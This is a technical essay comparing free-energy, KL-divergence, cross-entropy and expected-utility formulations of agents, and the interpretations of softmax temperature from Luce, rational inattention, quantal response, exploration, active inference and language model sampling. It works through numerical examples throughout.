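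If the agent chooses p\*, the costs are 0.691, −0.309 and −1.309. Subtracting them from the utilities 2, 1 and 0 leaves 1.309 in every case, so the agent is indifferent between the outcomes. If the agent puts all its probability on the best outcome, the adversary sets a cost of 1.099 on that outcome, which leaves 0.901. Randomising according to p\* therefore protects the agent against an adversary that penalises predictable behaviour.

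### Gottwald and Braun's two kinds of free energy

The soft value and p\* also solve a problem of inference. Suppose someone has lost a record of twenty outcomes and remembers only that their average utility was 1.55. Five combinations of best, middle and worst outcomes fit this average. The most common, with thirteen, five and two, can occur in 1,627,920 orders. The next most common, with twelve, seven and one, can occur in 1,007,760, and the rarest, with fifteen, one and four, in 77,520. If every order is equally likely in advance, the best guess is thirteen, five and two, the same proportions as in "spread".

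Gottwald and Braun motivate the principle of maximum entropy with a counting argument of this kind, which they take from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. As the number of outcomes grows, the logarithm of the number of orders, divided by the number of outcomes, approaches the entropy of the proportions. The most typical distribution that satisfies the constraint is therefore the one with the highest entropy.

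That distribution has the Boltzmann form. For positive β, multiplying the earlier result by β gives

β Σ p(o) U(o) − KL(p‖p0) ≤ log Z,

with equality only at p\*. (The inequality holds for negative β too.) Among all distributions with the same expected utility as p\*, the first term is constant, so p\* has the smallest KL divergence from p0. If p0 is uniform, it also has the highest entropy. It remains to find the β for which p\* has the required average. An average of 1.55 requires β = 0.942, which gives probabilities of 0.649, 0.253 and 0.099. An average of 1.9 requires β = 2.376, and any average below 1 requires a negative β.

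Here β is a Lagrange multiplier, a number introduced to enforce a constraint and adjusted until the constraint holds. The constraint can also be a limit on the KL divergence. For example, an agent that maximises expected utility with a limit of 0.266 nats chooses p\* at β = 1. *Local Max-Entropy and Free Energy Principles, Belief Diffusions and their Singularities* (2023) gives the physical version of this duality in two theorems, which state that the same Boltzmann distribution maximises entropy at a fixed average energy and minimises free energy at a fixed temperature.

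Gottwald and Braun call an objective of this sort a free energy from constraints, and they contrast it with variational free energy, which is a device for normalising a positive function φ. To convert one free energy into the other, set φ(o) = p0(o) exp(βU(o)). Then

Σ q(o) log [q(o)/φ(o)] = KL(q‖p0) − β Σ q(o) U(o) = −βF(q).

At β = 1, φ takes the values 2.463, 0.906 and 0.333. They add up to 3.702, so the minimum variational free energy is −log 3.702 = −1.309, which is the negative of the soft value. The minimiser is again p\*, because the two objectives differ only by the factor −β.

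Gottwald and Braun nevertheless hold that the two are "inherently distinct". In the constrained problem, one starts with a quantity such as utility and a requirement on its average, which determine β and explain why the solution is exponential. In variational inference, one starts with φ. One can always invent a utility and a β that produce φ, but the problem doesn't require them. The farmer's φ was 0.48 for good soil and 0.12 for poor soil. With a constant reference of 1, these numbers can be written as exp(βU) with β = 1 and utilities of −0.734 and −2.120, or with β = 2 and utilities half as large, and the crop gives no reason to prefer either.

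Other papers put more weight on the equivalence. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) describes minimising variational free energy and maximising entropy under a constraint as dual accounts that "tell the same story from opposing points of view". *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) claims a direct computational equivalence between the two problems, with −log of the model's joint probability as the energy. These claims are mathematically sound, but they don't answer Gottwald and Braun's objection. The farmer's posterior does maximise entropy among beliefs with an average energy of 1.011 (with two kinds of soil, it is the only such belief). But the farmer finds that average only by working out the posterior, whereas in the example of the lost record, the average of 1.55 was known at the start.

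It also matters whether φ stays fixed. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) treats variational inference as a generalisation of maximum entropy in which the energy can depend on the state of the system. Gottwald and Braun warn that if φ changes with q during the search, it is no longer clear what the minimisation achieves, a problem they find in some versions of active inference. As an extreme case, suppose φ is q(o) exp(βU(o)), with q in place of the fixed reference p0. The two copies of q cancel, which removes the cost of departing from a reference and leaves a variational free energy of −β times expected utility. Minimising it then puts all the probability on the best outcome.

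Extra computing power also has different effects under the two interpretations. If the KL term represents the effort of deliberating, extra power reduces that effort, which lowers τ and raises the probability of the best outcome from 0.665 towards 1. If the agent uses variational free energy only to approximate a fixed p\*, extra power improves the search and brings that probability closer to 0.665, but even with unlimited power the agent would still choose the worst outcome 9 per cent of the time.

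## Matching a target distribution versus seeking the best outcome

An agent that minimises the KL divergence from its predicted outcomes to the target P tries to make outcomes follow P. An agent that minimises the cross-entropy to the same target tries to get outcomes that are probable under P, which are the ones with high utility. The two objectives differ by the entropy of the outcomes. Subtracting H(Q) from the earlier formula for the cross-entropy gives

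KL(Q‖P) = log Z − β × EU − H(Q).

Since log Z is the same for every action, minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising EU + τH(Q). The agent therefore values each nat of entropy in the outcomes at τ units of utility.

At β = 1, the divergence is 0.408 for "sure" and 0.001 for "spread", whose probabilities almost match the target's. The KL minimiser therefore chooses "spread", with an expected utility of 1.55, over "sure", with an expected utility of 2. It would even rank an action that made all three outcomes equally likely above "sure", because its divergence is 0.309, although its expected utility is only 1.

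The score EU + τH(Q) has the same form as the utility-information free energy with a uniform reference. But in the model where deliberation takes effort, the entropy was that of the agent's choice, while here it also includes any randomness in the environment, which requires no deliberation.

The agent switches where the two divergences are equal. The log Z terms cancel, which leaves 2β = 1.55β + 0.857, so β = 0.857/0.45, or about 1.90.

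| β | KL for "sure" | KL for "spread" | KL minimiser takes |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 | 1.002 | 0.190 | spread |
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.001 | spread |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.186 | sure |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.544 | sure |

For any two actions, the switching point is the difference in entropy divided by the difference in expected utility. If the action with the higher expected utility also has at least as much entropy, the KL minimiser chooses the same action as the expected utility maximiser at every positive β.

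The choice now depends on the scale of utility. Utilities of 4, 2 and 0 express the same preferences between lotteries as 2, 1 and 0, according to von Neumann and Morgenstern. But doubling the utilities at β = 1 has the same effect as moving to β = 2, which changes the KL minimiser from "spread" to "sure".

The choice also depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose again that the worst outcome has ten versions, all with utility 0, and that "spread" makes them equally likely. This adds 0.230 nats to the entropy of "spread" and moves the switching point to 2.42. At β = 2, the divergences become 0.276 for "sure" and 0.089 for "spread", so the agent now takes "spread", although neither option's expected utility has changed. The same division did not change the cross-entropy minimiser's choice.

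### Why a KL minimiser prefers a coin toss

A KL minimiser violates the independence axiom at every β. This axiom, the last of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions, requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options not change the agent's preference between them.

Take two different outcomes x and y with the same utility. The target gives them the same probability, say p. Getting x for certain has a divergence of −log p, and so does getting y for certain, so the agent is indifferent between them. Now mix each option half and half with x. The first option becomes x or x, which is just x. The second becomes a fair coin toss between y and x. By independence, the agent should still be indifferent. But the divergence of the coin toss is

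½ log(½/p) + ½ log(½/p) = −log p − log 2,

which is lower by 0.693. The agent strictly prefers the toss.

This happens because entropy is not linear in the probabilities. The expected utility of a mixture is the average of its parts' expected utilities, but its entropy is higher than the average of their entropies unless the parts are identical. At β = 1.904, for example, the agent is indifferent between "sure" and "spread", but it would rather toss a coin to decide between them. The toss gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.825, 0.125 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.568 nats, while the average entropy of the two options is 0.428 nats.

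Raising β makes the coin toss less valuable in units of utility but never worthless. Its value is τ log 2, which is 0.693 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 100. At β = 1, the agent would give up a guaranteed outcome with utility 2 for a toss between two outcomes with utility 1.4 each. An observer could use such choices to measure β, which is impossible with an expected utility maximiser.

The switching point of 1.90 assumes that the agent must pick one action. If it can randomise, the change is gradual. Below β = 0.947 it always takes "spread", and above that it mixes the two. At β = 3 the best mixture takes "spread" 10.6 per cent of the time, which lowers the divergence from 0.051 to 0.013, whereas an expected utility maximiser never gains by randomising. No finite β makes the agent always take "sure", because giving a new outcome a small probability at first adds entropy faster than it reduces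 expected utility.

The pessimistic agent in the previous section still maximised expected utility, but for a utility function other than U. No utility function reproduces the KL minimiser's choices, because under any utility function a coin toss between two equally good outcomes has the same expected utility as either outcome.

### Holding the entropy fixed

If every action leads to the same entropy, the disagreement disappears. Sometimes the environment guarantees this. For example, a robot that always observes the result of its action with the same amount of sensor noise can't change the entropy of its observations by moving somewhere else. Where the entropy varies, Wentworth proposes adding variables to the description of the world until every action leads to the same entropy.

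In his example, an agent chooses whether a coin or a die will determine an outcome X. In the enlarged description, the coin toss and the die roll both happen whatever the agent does, and the world includes both results. The agent only chooses which result to copy into X. The target distribution has the same probabilities for X as before and makes all results of the coin and the die equally likely.

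For example, let X run from 1 to 6, and let the coin produce 1 or 2. Suppose that 1 and 2 have utility 1 and the other numbers have utility 0. The expected utility is 1 for the coin and 1/3 for the die. At β = 1, the cross-entropy is 1.245 for the coin and 1.911 for the die, so a cross-entropy minimiser chooses the coin. The KL divergence for X alone is 0.551 for the coin and 0.120 for the die, so a KL minimiser chooses the die.

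In the enlarged description, there are twelve equally likely combinations of coin and die, and the combination and the agent's choice together determine X. The total entropy is therefore log 12 = 2.485 under either choice. The target assigns each combination a probability of 1/12, which adds 2.485 to the cross-entropy. Subtracting the total entropy cancels this addition, so the new divergences equal the old cross-entropies, 1.245 for the coin and 1.911 for the die, and the KL minimiser now chooses the coin.

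The construction also works for "sure" and "spread". A wheel with twenty equal slots spins regardless of what the agent does. Under "spread", thirteen slots give the best outcome, five the middle one and two the worst. Under "sure", the agent ignores the wheel. At β = 1, the divergence for the outcome and the wheel together is 0.408 for "sure" and 0.858 for "spread".

Under the enlarged target the outcome and the wheel are independent, but under "spread" the wheel determines the outcome. This dependence increases the divergence by the mutual information between the two, which is the average number of nats of information that one provides about the other. For "spread" this is 0.857 nats, equal to the outcome's entropy, which the KL divergence of the outcome alone had subtracted. The construction adds that entropy back, so the agent makes the same choice as an expected utility maximiser.

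It also weakens the claim that the agent makes the world resemble a model. Before the change, "spread" came within 0.001 nats of the target. Afterwards the agent chooses an action that stays 0.408 nats away, and the world it is supposed to shape includes a wheel that nobody cares about. An agent that ignores the die may never roll it, and the description then includes the result of a roll that never happened. A reader of Wentworth's post suggested a variant, which Wentworth accepted, in which the added variable is independent of X and has just enough entropy to bring the total to a fixed level. That variable must then change with the action, adding 0.857 nats of irrelevant noise for "sure" and none for "spread".

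### A distribution as the goal

One could instead accept the disagreement and hold that matching a distribution is the better goal. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) build a general account of agents on this goal in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*. They describe an agent by an actual distribution and a target distribution over everything it senses, represents and does. The agent minimises the KL divergence from the actual distribution to the target. If it can change only its beliefs, this reduces to variational inference, as in the farmer's problem. If it can also change what it observes, the entropy of the observations is no longer constant, and the agent gains by seeking out rare ones. Designers of systems that learn from rewards often add a novelty bonus to encourage exploration, but in this account the objective already includes one. The argument is conceptual, and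 the paper has no experiments.

They argue that a distribution is the more general goal because any system's behaviour follows one, whereas some behaviour is not optimal under any utility function. In the running example, suppose a machine could give the three outcomes any probabilities, and it reliably produces 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. No utility function makes that mixture better than all the alternatives. At best, when the three utilities are equal, it ties with every other distribution. A target distribution equal to the mixture makes it the unique optimum.

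Because the account is so general, it can describe any system that has settled into a stable pattern. As Hafner and colleagues note, one can take the system's actual distribution as the target. The description then fits whatever the system does, so a good fit is no evidence that the system pursues anything.

They recover expected utility in the limit of a sharp target (large β), where the differences between the target's probabilities outweigh the entropy. The agent then correctly ranks any two actions with different expected utilities, but it still prefers tossing a coin between equally good outcomes. They also recover expected utility exactly by including the agent's own predicted distribution in the target. This cancels the entropy, as in the previous section, but leaves no fixed distribution to match.

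Hafner and colleagues summarise the divergence as an instruction to "optimize a function but don't be too confident". They connect the entropy term with avoiding overconfidence, stopping a search before it reaches a single answer, and allowing for errors in the model. These are good reasons for an agent to keep its beliefs or its search broad, but weaker reasons for it to want varied results. An agent that allows for errors in its model might well avoid "spread". The pessimist at β = −1 valued that action at 1.273, below the action's expected utility of 1.55, whereas the KL minimiser at β = 1 values it at 1.55 + 0.857 = 2.407.

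A better argument is that entropy leads the agent to learn. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) contrasts "divergence objectives" with "evidence objectives", which reward outcomes for being probable under the target. If s is a hidden state of the world that affects the observation o, the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(Q(o)‖P) = average over s of KL(Q(o|s)‖P) − I(o;s).

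The last term is the mutual information between observation and state, which is the information the agent expects to gain. An evidence objective includes no reward for this gain.

But only part of the entropy is information about the hidden state. If the result of "spread" depends on a hidden fact that the agent can work out from the result, the information gain is 0.857 nats. If the result depends on a random device that reveals nothing about the hidden state, the gain is zero. The divergence is 0.001 in both cases, so the KL minimiser is indifferent between them. Expected free energy, as *Decision, Inference, and Information* defines it, subtracts only the information gain from the cross-entropy.

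*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* also describes an evidence objective as keeping possible futures as narrow as possible, while *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes it as focusing on the mode of the target. The second description is more accurate, because cross-entropy doesn't penalise variety itself. A cross-entropy minimiser concentrates on the best outcome when there is only one, but if two outcomes tie for best, either one or any mixture of them minimises cross-entropy equally well.

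Variety is sometimes useful, as when people ask a language model for several different stories, but in medicine it can be undesirable. Suppose the three outcomes are full recovery, partial recovery and death, with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and a treatment called "sure" always produces full recovery. At β = 3, the target gives death a probability of about 0.002. A KL minimiser that can randomise gives 10.6 per cent of patients the unreliable treatment, because full recovery for everyone would not match the target. About one patient in a hundred dies as a result.

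Even if the target gives death only a very small probability, a KL minimiser that can randomise will bring about some deaths to match it. If the target gives death no probability at all, every treatment with any risk of death has an infinite divergence, so the agent can't rank two risky treatments when no safe one exists. With cross-entropy, a very small target probability for death expresses only how bad death is.

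### Conditioning on desired outcomes or on success

Gottwald and Braun also ask whether, in theories where an agent infers its actions from a desired distribution, the agent must match that distribution or only reach outcomes that have high probability under it. They compare the two answers in an example where the desired distribution assigns probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 to three outcomes. Action 1 always gives the first outcome. Action 2 gives either the second or the third, each with probability 1/2. Before any inference, the two actions are equally likely.

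If each of the two actions is tried 600 times, action 1 produces the first outcome all 600 times, and action 2 produces the second and third outcomes 300 times each.

To condition on the desired outcomes, the agent reweights the 1,200 runs so that the three outcomes have the desired counts of 400, 200 and 600. All 400 runs with the first outcome came from action 1, so action 1 gets a probability of 400/1,200, or 1/3. This method of updating on a distribution is called Jeffrey's rule. It is equivalent to drawing a goal from the desired distribution and then inferring which action probably led to it.

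To condition on success, the agent accepts each run with a probability equal to the desired probability of its outcome. It accepts 200 of the 600 runs with action 1. With action 2, it accepts 50 runs that had the second outcome and 150 that had the third. Both actions have 200 accepted runs, so each gets a probability of 1/2. This method belongs to control as inference, a machine learning approach that treats choosing an action as Bayesian inference.

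If the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its desired probability, action 1 has an expected utility of −1.099 and action 2 has −1.242, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes action 1. Gottwald and Braun instead let the agent choose each action with a probability that rises with its expected utility, and find a slight preference for action 1. If these probabilities are proportional to the exponential of expected utility, the agent chooses action 1 with probability 0.536.

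The table adds the KL divergence, treated the same way, so each action's probability is proportional to exp(−KL). It applies all four rules to "sure" and "spread" at β = 1.

| Rule | Probability of action 1 | Probability of "sure" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Condition on desired outcomes | 0.333 | 0.403 |
| Minimise KL | 0.366 | 0.400 |
| Condition on success | 0.500 | 0.570 |
| Maximise expected utility | 0.536 | 0.611 |

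In both examples the first two rules favour the action with varied outcomes. Gottwald and Braun accordingly group an early version of active inference, which scored actions by a KL divergence, with conditioning on desired outcomes. The resemblance is only partial, because conditioning on desired outcomes does not consider how achievable a goal is. Suppose action 2 produces the third and most desired outcome only once in a thousand runs, and the second outcome otherwise. Action 2 is still the only way to reach either outcome, so its probability stays at 2/3. The other three rules raise the probability of action 1 to about 0.67.

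Conditioning on success and maximising expected utility are closer to each other, but the first averages the desired probabilities and the second averages their logarithms. This matters when an action risks a disaster, because an agent that conditions on success considers only the successful runs and so ignores the disaster. If the desired probability of the second outcome falls to one in a million and that of the third rises to nearly 2/3, action 2 still has an average acceptance rate of 1/3, so conditioning on success leaves the two actions tied. The expected utility of action 2, however, falls to −7.11, and the expected utility rule gives action 1 a probability of 0.998.

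## What the temperature of a softmax policy means

A softmax policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). With expected utilities of 2 for "sure" and 1.55 for "spread", the agent takes "sure" with probability 0.511 at β = 0.1, 0.611 at β = 1 and 0.905 at β = 5. This policy is optimal for an agent whose objective penalizes departures from a reference distribution, but several other sets of assumptions also lead to it, and β means something different in each. It can reflect the size of an agent's errors, the penalty on using information, or how much variety an engineer wants. These interpretations can give the same probabilities for "sure" and "spread" but different predictions for what happens when the stakes rise or a third action becomes available.

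### Luce's axiom and random utility

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. Each option x can therefore be given a weight w(x), defined as its probability divided by that of a fixed benchmark option. Since these ratios are the same in every set of options, the probability of choosing x from a set is w(x) divided by the sum of the weights in that set. Writing w(x) as exp(v(x)) turns this into a softmax.

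That last step only changes the notation, because the axiom does not determine how an option's weight depends on its utility. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, consider the simplest rule, in which the weight equals the payoff. "Sure" then has probability 2/3.55 = 0.563. But adding 10 to both utilities, which changes no preference, lowers this to 12/23.55 = 0.510, and the rule does not work for negative payoffs. Suppose we require that adding a constant to every utility leave the choice probabilities unchanged. If g(u) is the weight of an option with utility u, scaled so that g(0) = 1, then g(u + c) = g(u) g(c). The only increasing functions with this property are the exponentials g(u) = exp(βu) with positive β, where β is the rate at which the log odds change with utility.

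Random utility models supply a mechanism. The agent adds an independent random error to the value of each action and takes the action with the highest total. Let the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). Multiplying every total by β gives βU + g, where g is a standard Gumbel draw. The highest total belongs to the action with the smallest T = exp(−βU − g). Since exp(−g) has an exponential distribution, T behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at the rate r = exp(βU). The probability that alarm i goes off first is

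∫ r_i exp(−r_i t) × exp(−t Σ r_j) dt = r_i / (r_i + Σ r_j),

where the sums run over the other alarms. This is the softmax formula.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, trace this result to unpublished work by Holman and Marley. They credit the converse, that only Gumbel errors produce the formula, to John Yellott and to Daniel McFadden, whose paper first circulated as *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). According to lecture notes from the University of Chicago (2023), McFadden's proof needs a further technical condition. Matějka and McKay see no clear economic or psychological reason why errors should follow a Gumbel distribution. With two actions, using normal errors instead makes little difference. At β = 1, each Gumbel error has a standard deviation of 1.28, and normal errors with the same standard deviation would give "sure"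 a probability of 0.598 instead of 0.611.

In this derivation β rises when the errors shrink. The errors may be the agent's, but Goeree and colleagues note that economists more commonly attribute them to factors that the analyst can't observe. For example, a commuter may always take the best route, but a survey may omit the reasons it is best. A better survey would then raise β without any change in the commuter's behaviour. If the errors are instead the commuter's own misjudgements, β rises with care or practice. One can also use the formula as a convenient curve without either interpretation. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) describes this practice with the words "used (misused)".

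### The Bradley–Terry model and the unit of utility

With two options, the softmax formula reduces to

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U_i − U_j))).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed this model in 1952 for data from paired comparisons. It follows from random utility because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, as Rodríguez explains in lecture notes. Engineers now use it to turn people's comparisons of a language model's replies into numerical scores.

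Suppose people prefer "sure" to "spread" in 611 of 1,000 comparisons. A statistician fits a difference d by minimising the cross-entropy between the observed choices and the model's predictions,

−0.611 log σ(d) − 0.389 log(1 − σ(d)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

The minimum is at σ(d) = 0.611, which gives d = 0.45, where d is β times the difference in utility. An agent with β = 1 and a difference of 0.45 makes the same choices as one with β = 10 and a difference of 0.045, so the comparisons can't separate how strong people's preferences are from how consistently they act on them. Bierlaire points out in *Derivation of the logit model* that econometricians usually set the scale to 1 for this reason, but that it still exists and matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. For example, a model fitted to hurried shoppers' choices will underestimate how consistently the same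 people choose when they have time.

Comparisons do determine the ratios between differences in utility. The middle outcome has utility 1, so at β = 1 people prefer "spread" to it with probability 0.634, for log odds of 0.55. Adding the log odds of 0.45 for "sure" against "spread" gives log odds of 1 for "sure" against the middle outcome, or a probability of 0.731. A different observed frequency would count against the model. We can infer these ratios only because people choose inconsistently. If they preferred "sure" in all 1,000 comparisons, the cross-entropy would keep falling as d grew, and we could infer only the order of the utilities.

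The ratios are also unreliable if β varies between the people who supply the comparisons. Suppose half of them have β = 5 and half have β = 0.1. Together they prefer "sure" to "spread" 70.8 per cent of the time and "sure" to the middle outcome 75.9 per cent of the time. The fitted differences are 0.89 and 1.15, so the second is 1.3 times the first, when it should be 2.2 times.

### A price on information

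Ortega and Braun penalize deliberation, so β rises when the penalty falls. Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, instead penalizes acquiring information about the world. Matějka and McKay apply it to choices from a list of actions. Their agent has prior beliefs about the payoffs and can investigate them in any way before choosing. The model subtracts λ from the agent's expected payoff for each nat by which the investigation reduces the entropy of its beliefs on average. Such a penalty arises if the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each carry the same penalty, because the reduction in entropy is proportional to the expected number of questions.

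The agent gains nothing by distinguishing two findings that lead to the same action, so an efficient investigation yields only a recommended action. Its cost is then λ times the mutual information between payoffs and actions. This equals λ times the average of KL(P(·|v)‖P0), where v is the list of actual payoffs and P0(i) is the overall probability of action i before the investigation. For a given P0, the agent faces in every state the trade-off between utility and a KL penalty, whose solution is

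P(i|v) = P0(i) exp(v_i/λ) / Σ P0(j) exp(v_j/λ).

So β is 1/λ. Here the agent chooses P0 to maximise the soft value, averaged over its prior beliefs, whereas Ortega and Braun's account takes P0 as given.

If the agent's prior beliefs do not distinguish between the actions, P0 is uniform and the policy is the ordinary softmax. For example, suppose one action is worth 2 and the other 1.55, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. At λ = 1, it acquires 0.025 nats of information and takes the better action with probability 0.611. But if the agent already knows that "sure" is better, it has nothing to learn and always takes "sure". It also acquires no information if it is already more than 61.1 per cent confident that a particular action is better. Rational inattention therefore can't explain an agent that knows the value of each action and still takes "spread" 39 per cent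 of the time, but errors of judgement or a fixed uniform default can.

Raising the payoffs can also help distinguish between explanations. If all payoffs double and λ stays the same, the probability of taking the better action rises from 0.611 to 0.711, just as it would if λ were halved. Errors of a fixed size would produce the same rise. In an earlier version by Sims, the agent's information capacity is fixed, so doubling the payoffs also doubles the implicit value of λ and leaves the probability at 0.611.

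Matějka and McKay's solution can give some actions zero probability, and several choices of P0 can be optimal. In *Inattention to States and Characteristics*, Engh (2025) derives a unique weighted softmax that gives every action a positive probability. The model subtracts a penalty from people's utility for learning about both their options, such as an insurance contract's coverage, and their own circumstances, such as their risk of a loss.

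We generally can't distinguish costly attention from random utility using choices made under a single prior. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given prior, rational inattention can reproduce any random utility model with additive errors if more general information costs are allowed. But the two can respond differently to a new option. Matějka and McKay give an example in which action 1 pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while action 2 pays 1/2 in both. If state 1 has probability 0.7 and λ = 1, the agent doesn't investigate and always takes action 2. Adding an action that pays 5 in state 1 and −5 in state 2 gives the agent a strong reason to learn the state. If it finds evidence of state 2, it may take action 1, which pays the most in that state. The overall probability of action 1 rises from 0 to 0.30, which is impossible in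 a random utility model because a new option can never make an existing one more likely.

A reference distribution adds another ambiguity because it also affects the odds between two actions. An indifferent agent whose reference distribution favours "sure" by 611 to 389 makes the same choices as an agent with a uniform one and β = 1. Matějka and McKay show how an analyst can separate the effect of the reference distribution from that of the utilities by changing the actions' consequences. When both actions have the same consequence, the utilities cancel, and any remaining imbalance comes from the reference distribution.

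### Objections to information as a cost of deliberation

A KL penalty doesn't depend on the steps of deliberation, so it can be the same for an easy decision and a very hard one. For example, suppose an agent must decide whether a 300-digit number is even and whether it has an even number of prime factors. If the agent starts at 50/50 on each question, the KL divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats for either answer. The first question only requires looking at the last digit, but the second may take a large computer many years. This objection is weaker for an agent that buys facts, for example from a database that may well charge the same amount for every query.

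An agent that must also work out the best trade-off faces a regress. Gottwald and Braun note that this problem affects every model in which agents reason about their own resources. Ortega and Lee avoid it by assuming that the agent cannot reason about its resources. Their agent tries to maximise expected utility until its resources run out, and to an outside observer the interrupted search looks as if it had maximised the free energy.

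Whether it looks that way depends on the search. The rejection procedure described earlier reproduces the softmax exactly, but some simple procedures do not. Suppose the agent draws two candidates uniformly at random from the three outcomes, with replacement, and keeps the better one. It obtains the best, middle and worst outcomes with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Because the utilities are evenly spaced, a softmax would give a constant ratio between successive probabilities. Here the ratios are 1.67 and 3, so an observer would infer β = 0.51 from the first and β = 1.10 from the second.

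The observer could remove the discrepancy by assigning new utilities with unequal steps. Ortega and Lee acknowledge that one can construct an objective that makes any given policy optimal, so this works for any behaviour. The "as if" reply therefore answers the regress, but it explains the choices only if the utilities have an independent source.

Gottwald and Braun also claim, more modestly, that the theory sets a limit on performance without providing a method of reaching it, as coding theory does for the length of messages. For example, the agent that draws two candidates has an expected utility of 1.444, and its distribution is 0.162 nats from uniform. The highest expected utility at that distance is 1.455, so the agent's search is nearly as good as the limit allows.

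### Mistakes in games

When several agents interact, one agent's mistakes change the value of the others' actions. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) describes an equilibrium in which each player chooses better actions more often but sometimes errs, and correctly anticipates how often the others will err. With Gumbel errors, each player follows a softmax policy over action values that depend on the other players' policies.

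Goeree and colleagues work through a game in which two players each decide whether to yield or insist. If only one insists, that player earns 6 and the other earns 2. If both make the same choice, they earn nothing. Let p be the probability that the other player yields. Yielding then earns 2(1 − p) on average, and insisting earns 6p. Without errors, the symmetric equilibrium has p = 0.25, where both actions earn 1.5 on average.

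At β = 0.4, this is no longer an equilibrium, because a softmax player who is indifferent yields half the time. Yielding half the time is not an equilibrium either. If both players did so, insisting would be worth 3 and yielding 1, and a softmax player would yield with probability 0.31. The equilibrium is p = 0.39, where yielding is worth 1.22, insisting is worth 2.34, and the softmax formula gives 0.39 again. In an experiment with these payoffs, Cooper and colleagues found that people yielded 37 per cent of the time.

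The parameter β again measures precision, and as it grows, the equilibrium approaches one in which players make no mistakes. Goeree and colleagues warn that a value of β that fits one experiment may not fit another with different subjects or payments. β is therefore hard to treat as a stable trait of human players.

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) raises the more basic problem that, if the errors can have any distribution, the theory is compatible with any behaviour in any game of this kind. The same problem arises with "sure" and "spread". If "sure" has no error, and "spread" has an error of +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, the average error is zero, but "spread" appears better 90 per cent of the time.

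Goeree and colleagues reply that applications almost always assume that errors are independent and have the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, the worse of two actions never has a probability above one half. The reply is sound, but it means that much of the theory's content comes from an assumption about errors. In a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always has a lower payoff than defecting, the assumption still allows any rate of cooperation below one half. The theory makes stronger predictions when one value of β has to fit several games.

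### Exploration

Random choices can help a reinforcement learning agent because it observes rewards only for the actions it tries. Designers therefore often add τ times the entropy of the policy to the objective, which gives a softmax over the agent's current estimates of value. Gottwald and Braun mention that the entropy term also discourages overly deterministic policies that bias the estimates of reward.

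Suppose the agent estimates "spread" correctly at 1.55 but has never tried "sure" and estimates it at 0. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will never discover its mistake. A softmax policy with β = 1 tries "sure" with probability 0.175, so it discovers the true value of 2 after about six choices on average. At β = 5, the probability is about one in 2,300. Once the agent has learned both values, a policy with β = 1 still takes "spread", the worse action, 39 per cent of the time, although it has nothing left to learn from it. The designer may therefore start with a low β and raise it as the estimates improve.

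### Confidence in active inference

In active inference, an agent chooses a policy as part of the same process that forms its beliefs. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues interpret β as the precision of the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour, or how confident it is in them. The agent infers the value of β that minimises its variational free energy, rather than having a designer or analyst set it, and is more confident when its goals are attainable.

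A simplified model shows how this can work. Let the value Q of each action be minus its cross-entropy to the target at β = 1, which was −0.408 for "sure" and −0.858 for "spread". Let the agent's prior over β have density exp(−β), and take the reference function

φ(a, β) = exp(−β) exp(βQ(a)).

If the agent keeps separate beliefs about a and β, minimising the variational free energy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(bQ(a)), where b is the expected value of β. It also gives b = 1/(1 − average Q). Solving the two equations gives b = 0.62, so the agent takes "sure" with probability 0.570.

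If both actions become worse by 1, the difference between them is still 0.45, so an ordinary softmax policy would not change. In this model, however, b falls to 0.38 and the probability of "sure" falls to 0.543. The agent becomes less decisive because neither action now brings it close to its goal. This effect depends on the choice of reference function. Dividing exp(βQ(a)) by its sum over the actions for each β cancels any constant added to all the values, so the confidence no longer depends on how attainable the goal is.

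### Sampling from a language model

A language model assigns a score to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Training by cross-entropy pushes the softmax of these scores towards the frequencies in the training text. Before any further training on rewards, the scores are therefore estimates of log-probabilities, up to a constant. Whoever runs the model can divide the scores by a sampling temperature τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, these become 0.854, 0.126 and 0.020 at τ = 0.5, and 0.497, 0.308 and 0.195 at τ = 2.

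The operator can change this temperature without changing what the model has learned. Lowering it makes the model produce likely continuations more often, whether or not anyone prefers them. If most of the training text on a topic repeats a misconception, a lower temperature makes the model repeat it more often. Calling the log-probabilities utilities, as Ortega and Braun's conversion allows, adds no evidence that the model or its users want the more probable tokens.

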